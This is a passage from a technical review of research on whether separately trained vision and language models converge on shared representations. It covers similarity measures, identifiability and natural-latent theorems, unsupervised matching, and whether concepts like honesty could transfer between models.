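They also tested whether the trend had continued by evaluating 55 language models with the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict the scores of newer, stronger ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the new scores less accurately than the new models' average did. Agreement with vision had levelled off while the models kept improving. But on two measures closer to text prediction and common sense, the old trend partly continued.

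Herbst and colleagues attribute much of the apparent plateau to the captions. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. On the Wikipedia items, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46. On a dataset with careful, detailed captions, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. Clean captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. Agreement with DINOv3 did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematical word problems, which depend less on knowing what things look like.

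These two results are compatible, because a correlation across 21 models, some of them older, can be strong even if the newest models fall below a line drawn through the oldest. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result supports a continuing trend only in coarse agreement.

### Who is next to whom, and how far away

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that these measures differ in two ways, so the global measures might have lost their trend because they are global or because they are sensitive to exact distances.

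To separate the two, You et al. used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items into one network. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, the score was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

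They then added distances gradually. A link or neighbour that both models share counts fully only if both place it at the same relative distance, and counts for less the more the distances differ:

weight = exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, and τ sets the tolerance. A 10 per cent mismatch reduces the weight only to 0.91 when τ = 1, but to 0.39 when τ = 0.1 and almost to zero when τ = 0.01.

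| Tolerance τ | Neighbour agreement that remains | Spanning-tree agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fall almost in step, which suggests that sensitivity to distance matters more than the difference between local and global. Part of the drop to about 5 per cent comes from the formula, which would produce some decline for any two models that are not identical. Working backwards from the first two rows, the distances typically differ by something like 10 to 20 per cent, which is modest in absolute terms but could be large compared with how much the distances vary. The tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened as the tolerance shrank, which is more informative than the drop itself. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

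### A lattice of criteria

By the autumn of 2026, studies had given several accounts of what the same kinds of models share: a model of reality, local neighbourhoods, coarse categories, or relations without distances. In October, Shi and colleagues argued that much of the conflict arises because the studies apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold. The order of the distances also determines the spanning tree, but the tree and the neighbour sets don't determine each other. The tests, ordered by strength, therefore form a branching structure that mathematicians call a lattice.

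On this account, the Platonic hypothesis concerns agreement on all distances, which is at the top of the lattice, but the evidence offered for it is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. That criticism is logically correct, whatever the experiments show. Shi and colleagues then reexamine each of the later studies.

They argue, against Gröger and colleagues, that the CKA trend may have disappeared only because the calibration threshold for the best-matching layers grew faster than the score. They tested this on four families of language models. In the table, a trend of 1 means CKA with vision models always rises with the language model's size, and −1 means it always falls.

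| Family | Parameters | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, and survived in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. The loss of the trend may therefore be a product of the procedure.

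They do not show that global convergence is happening, and conclude only that the question remains open. Two of the model families have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing models. Without clipping, the trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend that had seemed robust can reverse, at least in one family at one depth.

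Shi and colleagues argue, against *Back into Plato's Cave*, that keeping the number of nearest neighbours (k) fixed while the collection grows moves the test to shorter distances. As they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. When the ratio of k to the collection's size was the same, results for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4 per cent. The drop is therefore at least partly an effect of scale.

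This corrects the interpretation of the numbers but doesn't overturn the main finding, because the overlap between other pairs of models did not collapse on the same test. Each time the collection doubled in size, vision–language pairs lost about a third of their overlap, pairs of vision models lost about 14 per cent, and pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point lost less than 1 per cent. If the shorter distances alone were responsible, all three would have fallen by similar amounts. *Back into Plato's Cave* had already described the growing collection as a progressively finer test, so the two papers disagree more about terminology than about the facts.

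**Spanning trees.** The reply to You and colleagues is more damaging, because it shows that their supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two models shared in the pairs Shi and colleagues examined. You and colleagues had also found a correlation of 0.968 between the spanning-tree and neighbour scores. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in at least 93 per cent of pairs, which suggests some agreement beyond the local scale, but there was no clear sign that this agreement grows with model size.

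The lattice also allows a more favourable reading, in which vision and language models might order all the distances identically and differ only in how they stretch them. That would lower CKA but not neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues checked this by fitting curves that convert one model's distances into the other's. The best increasing curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a straight line, taking the median over pairs. The models therefore differ in which items they place closer together, not just in how they stretch the distances. Theory in a simplified mathematical setting also predicts that two different training objectives lead to the same ordering of distances, but when Shi and colleagues trained small image networks with those objectives, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs.

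### Other designs and other kinds of data

*The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on electrical recordings of brain activity, points out that most of this evidence concerns images and text. Much of the evidence also comes from models built on one architecture, the transformer. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared systems that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. Each system combined a ready-made vision model with a newly trained predictor, and the predictors all had the same design.

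Over ten passes through the training data, predictors that received their input from different transformer-based vision models became more similar to a reference predictor. Similarity usually dropped after the first pass, when the predictor had already transformed its input, and then often rose again, so it was not simply inherited from the vision models. The predictor attached to ResNet, an older model with a different architecture, stayed far from the reference in all five environments.

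Li and colleagues take this to mean that architecture limits convergence. But the ResNet system also performed much worse, succeeding 26 per cent of the time in one task, compared with 90 per cent for the reference system. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that weak models will differ from strong ones, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of skill, although Li and colleagues report that similarity and planning skill were partly independent. The result is at least a reason to suspect that models with "different designs" in these studies are less different than the phrase suggests.

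### How fine a concept the agreement can cover

Agreement between vision and language models holds steady as collections grow when it is measured over the nearest 1 per cent of items, which is about ten neighbours among 1,024 items or 150,000 among 15 million. This agreement could help identify a concept that separates groups of about that size from everything else. "Animal" is a plausible example because a mapping for it would rest on the kind of broad grouping that models of images and text appear to share, although none of these experiments tested it individually.

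An "honest but mistaken" statement and a lie can use exactly the same words and differ only in what the speaker believed. Any language model will often represent the two similarly, so telling them apart depends on the fine distinctions where vision and language models stop agreeing. Telling a diamond from a good glass copy raises the same problem. Better photographs wouldn't help much with honesty, since a picture of someone speaking seldom shows whether they believe what they say.

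Two language models agree at a much finer level, and a researcher could compare those instead, but they are more alike to begin with. The two OpenLLaMA models that had the same nearest neighbour for about 60 per cent of items came from one family, and the pairs that lost almost no overlap as the collection grew differed only in their random starting points. In these experiments, agreement becomes coarser as the models become more different. For a concept such as "honest but mistaken", the available agreement therefore comes mainly from models that have the most in common besides the world they describe.

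## When theory says two models must share representations

In experiments, separately trained models agree only partly, and they agree less the more they differ. Several theorems give conditions under which two models would have to agree completely. Depending on the theorem, the models would share the same distances between items, the same space of vectors up to a linear map, or a single variable. Real models never meet these conditions exactly, so the theorems are useful mainly for finding out which departures from the conditions break the guarantee.

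### An idealised world

Huh and colleagues supported the Platonic hypothesis with an argument about a simplified world made up of a sequence of separate events, such as rain falling or an umbrella opening. Observers see only a photograph or a caption of each event. The argument assumes that neither loses any information, meaning that every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either. Such a one-to-one mapping is called a *bijection*.

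The model is a *contrastive learner*. It receives pairs of observations and has to tell positive pairs, which come from events close together in time, from negative pairs, whose members come from random times. It scores a pair by the dot product of the two representations. The derivation has three steps:

1. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and P(a) the probability of drawing a on its own. A negative pair then consists of a and b with probability P(a)P(b).
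2. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair (a, b) is positive are P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)), times a constant that depends only on the mix of positive and negative pairs in training.
3. The best possible learner outputs the logarithm of those odds, so

h(a)·h(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The logarithm on the right is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often and negative if less often. A second common training method, in which the learner picks the true partner from a set of candidates, gives the same result.

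Suppose 20 per cent of events are rain, 20 per cent are umbrellas opening and 60 per cent are sunshine. The table gives the share of positive pairs of each kind, counting (rain, umbrella) and (umbrella, rain) separately. Umbrellas have the same figures as rain.

| Pair | Expected by chance | Actual | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain | 4% | 10% | log 2.5 = 0.92 |
| Rain, umbrella | 4% | 8% | log 2 = 0.69 |
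| Rain, sunshine | 12% | 2% | log (1/6) = −1.79 |
| Sunshine, sunshine | 36% | 56% | log 1.56 = 0.44 |

Not every table of numbers can be a table of dot products, but this one becomes one when the learner adds a constant of about 0.6 to every entry. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists under a condition they call somewhat strict. Among other things, the condition requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance. Rain and umbrellas do occur together more often than chance, yet a suitable constant still exists in this example, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

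The argument so far covers one kind of data, but it extends to others if we assume that observations lose no information. If captions replace the photographs, the caption for rain appears near the caption for an umbrella in 8 per cent of pairs, as the photographs did. A model trained only on captions therefore learns the same PMI table as one trained only on photographs. Their kernels can differ by a constant, but adding a constant to every dot product does not change the distances between items, so the two models agree on every distance. This is the strongest kind of agreement in Shi and colleagues' ordering of tests.

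### Captions that leave things out

Suppose the writer uses the caption "wet weather" for both rain and umbrellas. The caption makes up 40 per cent of events, and 36 per cent of pairs are "wet weather" with "wet weather", compared with 16 per cent by chance. Its PMI with itself is therefore log 2.25, or 0.81. In the vision model, the PMI is still 0.92 for two rain events and 0.69 for rain and an umbrella. In the language model it is 0.81 for both, so the model cannot distinguish rain from umbrellas. It can still distinguish both from sunshine, because "wet weather" and sunshine have a PMI of −1.79, as before.

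The models now agree on the broad distinction but not the fine one, much as vision and language models do in experiments. The broad distinction is unchanged here only because rain and umbrellas had the same relation to sunshine. In general, merging events also distorts the figures for broad distinctions.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails for observations that lose information or contain randomness. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which agreement rises only to a cap set by the information the two kinds of input share and by each model's capacity. They leave open whether this cap matters in practice. *Back into Plato's Cave* concludes that it does, based on tests with richer captions. But the gains from longer captions levelled off, so missing information may not be the only thing keeping the scores down.

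Huh and colleagues also tested the PMI idea on real data. They took 300,000 pairs of pixels, each pair at most four pixels apart, from a collection of small photographs, and arranged the colours so that pairs with high PMI lay close together. They then arranged 20 colour words by their distances in two language models. The layouts were roughly the same, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. This is encouraging but narrow evidence, since colour has only a few dimensions and a colour word leaves out little of what a picture of the colour shows.

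### What counts as a pair

The contrastive learner's representation depends on which observations it treats as belonging together. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) built a theorem on this dependence in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar representations to two inputs that its designers treat as views of the same thing. A second part of the training objective stops it from giving every input the same representation.

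The theorem again assumes a finite world in which each observation determines the world's state. If the pairs used to train an image model and a text model link the same world states with the same frequencies, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then both models learn the same representation up to rotation. This is because swapping photographs for captions only renames the states, so both models are solving the same problem.

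Balestriero and LeCun also bound the damage when the pairs differ. Let K₁ and K₂ be tables of how strongly the two training sets link each pair of states. For representations with k entries, the typical distance between the models after the best rotation is at most

(2√2 / δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

where the double bars have the same meaning as in the CKA formula and δ measures how clearly the k strongest patterns in the second table stand out from the next one. A small mismatch in the pairs therefore does little harm to patterns that stand out clearly, but can scramble faint ones.

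Much of the mismatch comes from details that belong to one kind of data, such as a caption's wording or a photographer's viewpoint. If a text model is trained on pairs of fragments from the same caption, the fragments share wording, so training encourages the model to represent it. If the model uses a quarter of its directions for wording, its squared error against an image model is at least a quarter of the maximum, because nothing in the image corresponds to those directions. Two captions written by different people for the same photograph share the scene but not the wording.

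Balestriero and LeCun tested this by training text models of the same size on the same captions and comparing each with a separately trained image model. Neighbour overlap was 0.062 for a model trained on pairs of different captions of one photograph, 0.047 for one trained on pairs of fragments from one caption, and 0.042 for one trained to predict the next word. Overlap by chance was 0.01. On a large web collection, the first method needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction to reach the same overlap with the vision model DINOv2. Its best score on the 1,024 Wikipedia items was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

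That last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because an automatic captioner that had seen the image wrote two of the three descriptions of each web image. A score of 0.184 also means fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. The experiment did not fully meet the theorem's conditions, because DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs and a caption never determines everything in a picture. It does support the claim that the choice of pairs strongly affects agreement. But designers have to decide which descriptions belong to one scene, so in this theory the shared representation reflects their choices as well as the world.

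### Equal predictions

Most language models learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A separate line of theory, called *identifiability*, concerns how far a model's predictions determine its internal representation. It requires no assumption about how the data were generated.

The theory covers models that turn dot products into probabilities with a function called *softmax*. The model has a representation h(x) for the input and an output vector v(y) for each possible token y, and assigns the probability

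p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·v(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·v(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models with equally long representations give the same probabilities for every input, then h′(x) = A h(x) for some invertible matrix A, which is the same for all inputs.

The proof compares two tokens, y and z. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

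log [p(y | x) / p(z | x)] = h(x)·(v(y) − v(z))

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. If the representation has M entries, we can pick M pairs of tokens and use the differences v(y) − v(z) as the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x), and if both matrices are invertible, h′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀh(x).

The matrices are invertible only if the differences between output vectors point in M independent directions, which Roeder and colleagues call the *diversity condition*. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model such as GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries in its representation, so it has more than enough outputs.

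A linear probe for one model can be converted into an equally accurate probe for the other. Suppose one model of the vault stores (*a*, *c*), where *a* records whether the diamond is there and *c* records whether the footage is convincing. An equivalent model might store (*a* + 3*c*, *c*). A probe can recover *a* using the direction (1, 0) in the first model and (1, −3) in the second.

Distances between the same situations can differ from one model to the other. In the first model, an undetectable theft at (−1, 1) is as far from the diamond in plain view, at (1, 1), as it is from an obvious theft, at (−1, −1). In the second model, it is more than three times as far from the obvious theft as from the diamond in plain view. Two models that satisfy the theorem perfectly can therefore have different nearest neighbours and a low CKA, so low scores on those measures do not show that the theorem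 fails in practice, and high scores are not direct evidence for it.

The theorem also covers only the last layer before the softmax. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that linear maps related the models' last layers more closely than three earlier layers. Many concept mappings, including the opposites vectors from layers 14 and 22 described earlier, come from layers the theorem does not cover.

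*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes the diversity condition and the requirement that representations have the same length. It proves that equal predictions determine only the part of the representation that affects the output. If a model's representation has three entries but its output vectors use only two of them, the third can hold anything, and another model with the same predictions could distort it or leave it out. A direction that a probe finds in that third entry is therefore not evidence of what other models contain.

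Marconato and colleagues prove an all-or-none result for the part of a model's representation that affects its output. Suppose a linear probe on one model's representation of a text can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" If the directions involved lie in the part that affects predictions, a linear probe can do the same in every model with the same predictions.

### Nearly equal predictions

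No two separately trained language models make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of how far apart their predictions are is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

averaged over inputs. It is zero when the predictions are equal, and training a model to predict data amounts to reducing its KL divergence from the process that generated them. It would be natural to expect that a small KL divergence makes two representations nearly equal up to a linear map.

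Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have arbitrarily close output distributions while their representations are far from linearly related. They constructed the second model from the first by shuffling the output vectors among the labels and moving each input's representation along with its label.

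In one example, six labels have output vectors of length 18, spaced evenly around a circle. Each picture's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's output vector.

| Position on the circle | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | cat | dog | horse | lorry | van | car |
| Second model | cat | horse | lorry | dog | van | car |

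Both models give a picture of a cat a probability of about 0.9998 of being a cat, but they disagree on the probability that it is a dog. In the first model, "dog" is next to "cat" and gets a probability of about 1 in 8,000. In the second, it is on the opposite side and gets about 2 in 10 million billion. The KL divergence between the models is still below 0.006, because it weights each disagreement by a probability that is already tiny. Longer output vectors can make the divergence arbitrarily small.

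But no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, and "cat" is opposite "lorry" in the first model but opposite "dog" in the second. The identifiability proof relied on logarithms of probability ratios, which differ enormously between a probability of 1 in 8,000 and one of practically zero.

In a numerical version of the construction, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the *mean canonical correlation* stayed at about 0.001. This correlation is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly and 0 when no linear map relates them at all.

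They also looked for the effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network's last representation had only two dimensions, so that they could plot it. Trucks and cars were neighbours in every training run, but in one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. These two networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their representations had a mean canonical correlation of 0.55.

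This shows that equally good models can arrange the same classes differently. But it is not an example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces arbitrary choices about which classes are neighbors, which a representation with thousands of dimensions has much more room to avoid.

### Distances that restore the guarantee

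To recover a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, rescales them and measures how much the difference varies across inputs and labels. It takes the worst case instead of an average weighted by probability, so a disagreement about an unlikely label counts as much as one about a likely label. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is again the number of entries. In the shuffled models, the new distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

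The bound is hard to use. The dissimilarity measure never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for a representation with two entries and about 0.0007 for one with 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler distance. The *logits* are the dot products that go into the softmax, and the logit distance is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits after centring. A small logit distance guarantees that the models' representations are close to linearly related. It also guarantees that if a linear probe can read a concept from one model, some linear probe can read it from the other, with an error that shrinks as the logit distance does.

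KL divergence bounds the logit distance only when both models give every output a probability of at least some τ > 0. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be higher than 1 in 50,000, so the multiplier is at least about 23 million. Two language models would therefore need a KL divergence of about 0.00000004 or less for the bound to guarantee a logit distance of at most 1.

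The difference shows up in *distillation*, which trains a "student" model to copy a "teacher". In one experiment, the teacher classified synthetic pictures of birds into 33 species, and linear probes could also read 33 attributes from its representations, such as the colour of the crest. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities using KL divergence classified the species at least as well as the teacher, but probes for the attributes did little better than random guessing. With the more stable version of training to match logits, students came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on attributes.

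A model can therefore copy another's answers but lose its readable concepts. The logit-trained students also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, so the experiment does not compare students that are equally close by that measure. The result is still a reason for caution, because benchmark scores and training losses provide even less information about unlikely outputs than KL divergence does.

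### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when two agents must share a particular variable, whereas identifiability concerns whole representations. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities to everything in some set of observations, but may explain those observations with different hidden, or *latent*, variables. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

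Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Two properties matter:

- A latent *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once its value is known. It then accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other.
- A latent is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work out its value.

A *natural latent* has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated regions, each small but containing a great many molecules. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, so temperature is very nearly redundant. Once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about the other, so temperature very nearly mediates between them.

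Other facts about the gas fail one of the tests. The speed of a single molecule isn't redundant, because the other region contains no information about it. A list of every molecule's position and velocity mediates trivially but isn't redundant either. If one end of the container were hot and the other cold, no single temperature would qualify.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. Alice can compute her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and always get the same answer. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Alice's two results are independent too. Two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant. Alice's latent can therefore take only one value for each value of Bob's, so his determines hers.

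The guaranteed-translation theorem follows. Suppose both agents' latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half is the result just proved. For the "only if" half, X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once either is known, so Bob could use either one as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

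Unlike exact identifiability, these results tolerate small errors in their main conditions. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority, mostly from coins that are nearly fair (a yes-or-no question with even odds carries 1 bit). The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. However, it assumes that Alice and Bob assign identical probabilities to the observations.

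Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined exactly from either part alone and that accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the separate, empirical claim that the world contains many approximate ones.

### Could "honest" qualify?

Let "honest" mean that a speaker believes what they are saying. To apply the theorem, a researcher must first choose the parts. Suppose X₁ is the transcript of a statement and X₂ is the speaker's private diary entry for the same day.

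The honesty of a single statement is not redundant in the transcript, since a lie and an honest mistake can use identical words. As with the coin, taking more material can create redundancy, but here the redundant concept would be the speaker's general honesty, not the honesty of one statement. The first 500 statements a person makes about their business, together with the facts, might reveal how often that person lies, and so might the next 500.

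Mediation also fails, because the transcript and the diary share a topic, a vocabulary and a mood, and knowing that the speaker was honest does not account for any of those. This failure is less serious because the central theorem requires mediation only from the other agent's latent. If "honest" were redundant, any system whose latents fully explained the connection between transcript and diary would have to contain it, along with the topic, vocabulary and mood.

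The crucial requirement is therefore that separate parts of the world each determine whether the speaker believed the statement. Some lies meet this requirement, such as a lie that a bank record and a message to an accomplice each reveal. A well-concealed lie does not, because it leaves evidence in at most one place, and researchers would most like AI systems to help detect lies of this kind.

The vault example has the same difficulty. Let the two parts be the footage from two cameras. In an undetectable theft, both cameras show the diamond in its place. The footage from either camera is enough to work out *c*, that the footage is convincing, but neither reveals *a*, that the diamond is gone. The theorem guarantees that a system which explains the connection between the cameras will contain *c*, but not that it will contain *a*.

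The theorem also assumes that agents have explicit latent variables that account for all the dependence between the parts. A neural network has layers of numbers, and nothing ensures that any group of them accounts for all of that dependence.

### A kernel, a space or a variable

A researcher who has found a concept in one model and wants to find it in another would get different help from each of the three theories.

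| Theory | What has to match | What the models share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised world | How often every pair of events occurs together | All distances between items | Rotation and position |
| Linear identifiability | Predictions for every input and every token | The last layer's space, up to an invertible linear map | Distances and nearest neighbours |
| Natural latents | Probabilities of two parts of the world | One variable | How and where each model stores it |

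A shared kernel is the most informative kind of match, because every cluster or direction in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Finding the rotation that links the two representations takes at least as many matched examples as a representation has entries, usually hundreds or thousands. If the representations match only up to a linear map, every linear probe is preserved but clusters are not, so a concept identified as "everything close to these ten examples" might not transfer.

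A natural latent is determined by the second system's latents, but the theorem gives no such map for calculating it, which might be too complicated for any linear probe. However, the theorem covers systems of any design, including ones with nothing resembling a last layer, and it is the only one of the three that identifies a particular variable. The other two identify only a space of vectors, in which the researcher still has to choose a direction.

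## Whether agreement picks out individual concepts

Two models can agree on every distance between items without those distances determining which direction represents a given concept. This is a problem for the second premise of the argument from agreement, that agreement identifies individual concepts. Two kinds of symmetry could make the premise false, and irregularities in real data remove only one of them.

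### A rotation and a triangle

Suppose model A represents statements as points in a plane, with honesty on the horizontal axis and politeness on the vertical. Model B has the same points, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and polite | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Honest and rude | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Dishonest and polite | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Dishonest and rude | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

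Every distance is the same in both models, so CKA gives a perfect score. But B's horizontal axis separates honest, polite statements from dishonest, rude ones, and its vertical axis separates flattery from bluntness. People can interpret both pairs of axes. Researchers who look for concepts along the axes will find honesty in A and flattery in B. If they consider all directions instead, they will find an exact counterpart in B for every direction in A, so the agreement supports "honest" no more strongly than "flattering" or any blend of the two.

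Now suppose that both models represent three concepts, each equally far from the other two, and nobody knows which point in A corresponds to which in B. There are six ways to match the points, and all six preserve the distances. One known link would leave only two. If the distances were 3, 4 and 5, only one matching would preserve them, so no known links would be needed.

Irregular distances therefore solve the triangle problem but not the plane problem. If the statements formed an irregular cloud, we could work out exactly how B is rotated relative to A, but every direction in A would still have a counterpart in B. The reason, which Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, is that a vector carries information about an item only through its relations to other vectors. These relations can show that two points correspond, but not what either point should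 be called.

### Matching without paired examples

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether real distances are irregular enough to match images with words. For each of ten classes, such as cats and ships, they averaged a vision model's representations of many photographs and a language model's representations of several phrases about the class. They then tried all 3,628,800 ways of matching the ten points in one model with the ten in the other, and kept the matching π with the smallest total mismatch:

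Σ (d_V(i, j) − d_L(π(i), π(j)))²

Here d_V and d_L are distances in the vision and language models, and the sum runs over all pairs of classes.

The vision model DINOv2 did best. It reached 80 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs and, with a different language model, 100 per cent on a collection of sharper photographs with the same ten classes. Chance is 10 per cent. The results could vary a lot depending on which photographs went into the averages. One pairing of DINOv2 with a language model averaged 69.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

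A matching that fits the distances fairly well can still be mostly wrong. In a comparison of search methods, random matchings had an average mismatch of 1.81 and the best possible matching had 0.32. Two faster methods reached a mismatch of about 0.54 but matched only 19 and 38 per cent of the classes correctly.

To test larger sets of classes, Schnaus and colleagues took two collections with 100 classes each and tried subsets of different sizes. They chose the subsets whose distances agreed best under the correct matching, which requires knowing that matching. Even then, accuracy was high mainly for subsets of fewer than 40 classes. This shows that well-matched sets of classes exist, but not that a researcher without labels could find them. In a test closer to working without labels, a program sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters without using the class labels, and the researchers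 matched the clusters to words. The best average accuracy was 51 per cent.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched the whole vector spaces of embedding models, which represent a passage of text as a single vector. They trained a translation program, vec2vec, on a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so no vector had a counterpart in the other set. The program maps both models' vectors into a shared space and out again. It is trained to produce vectors statistically similar to the target model's, to recover the original vector after a round trip, and to preserve the dot products between passages. For one pair of models, dropping either the round-trip or the dot-product requirement reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to about zero.

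To test the program, the researchers translated the vector for a new passage and looked for the closest of 8,192 real vectors from the target model. The closest one belonged to the same passage in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models. The results are less impressive for three of the models, which build on the same older network, BERT, because their vectors matched correctly at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. Models built on different networks provide stronger evidence. Their untranslated vectors matched no better than chance, but their translated vectors matched correctly 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

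The method is fragile, though. Only three of 15 training runs between unrelated models succeeded in one test, and the main results come from the best of several runs. A researcher with no paired passages would need another way to recognise a successful run. With 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy was 1 per cent, and with 50,000 it was 81 per cent. On medical records, which differ from the Wikipedia-based training text, accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Accuracy in translating to or from CLIP, which learned partly from images, ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

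These experiments match points, such as a passage or the average of a class, but a concept like honesty is usually a direction or a region. Jha and colleagues came closer to testing concepts by comparing translated vectors for tweets with the target model's vectors for 19 topic names. The closest name was correct for 24 to 38 per cent of tweets, about as often as when a single model represented both tweets and names. Disease descriptions transferred less well. Between unrelated models, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 9 to 36 per cent of medical records, compared with 76 to 100 per cent within a single model.

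People supplied the names in this test by choosing words and running them through the target model. This works for topics, because a tweet about sport resembles the word "sport", but it would not work for honesty. An honest statement about the weather resembles the word "weather", while the statements that resemble "honest" are mostly about honesty, whether or not they are true.

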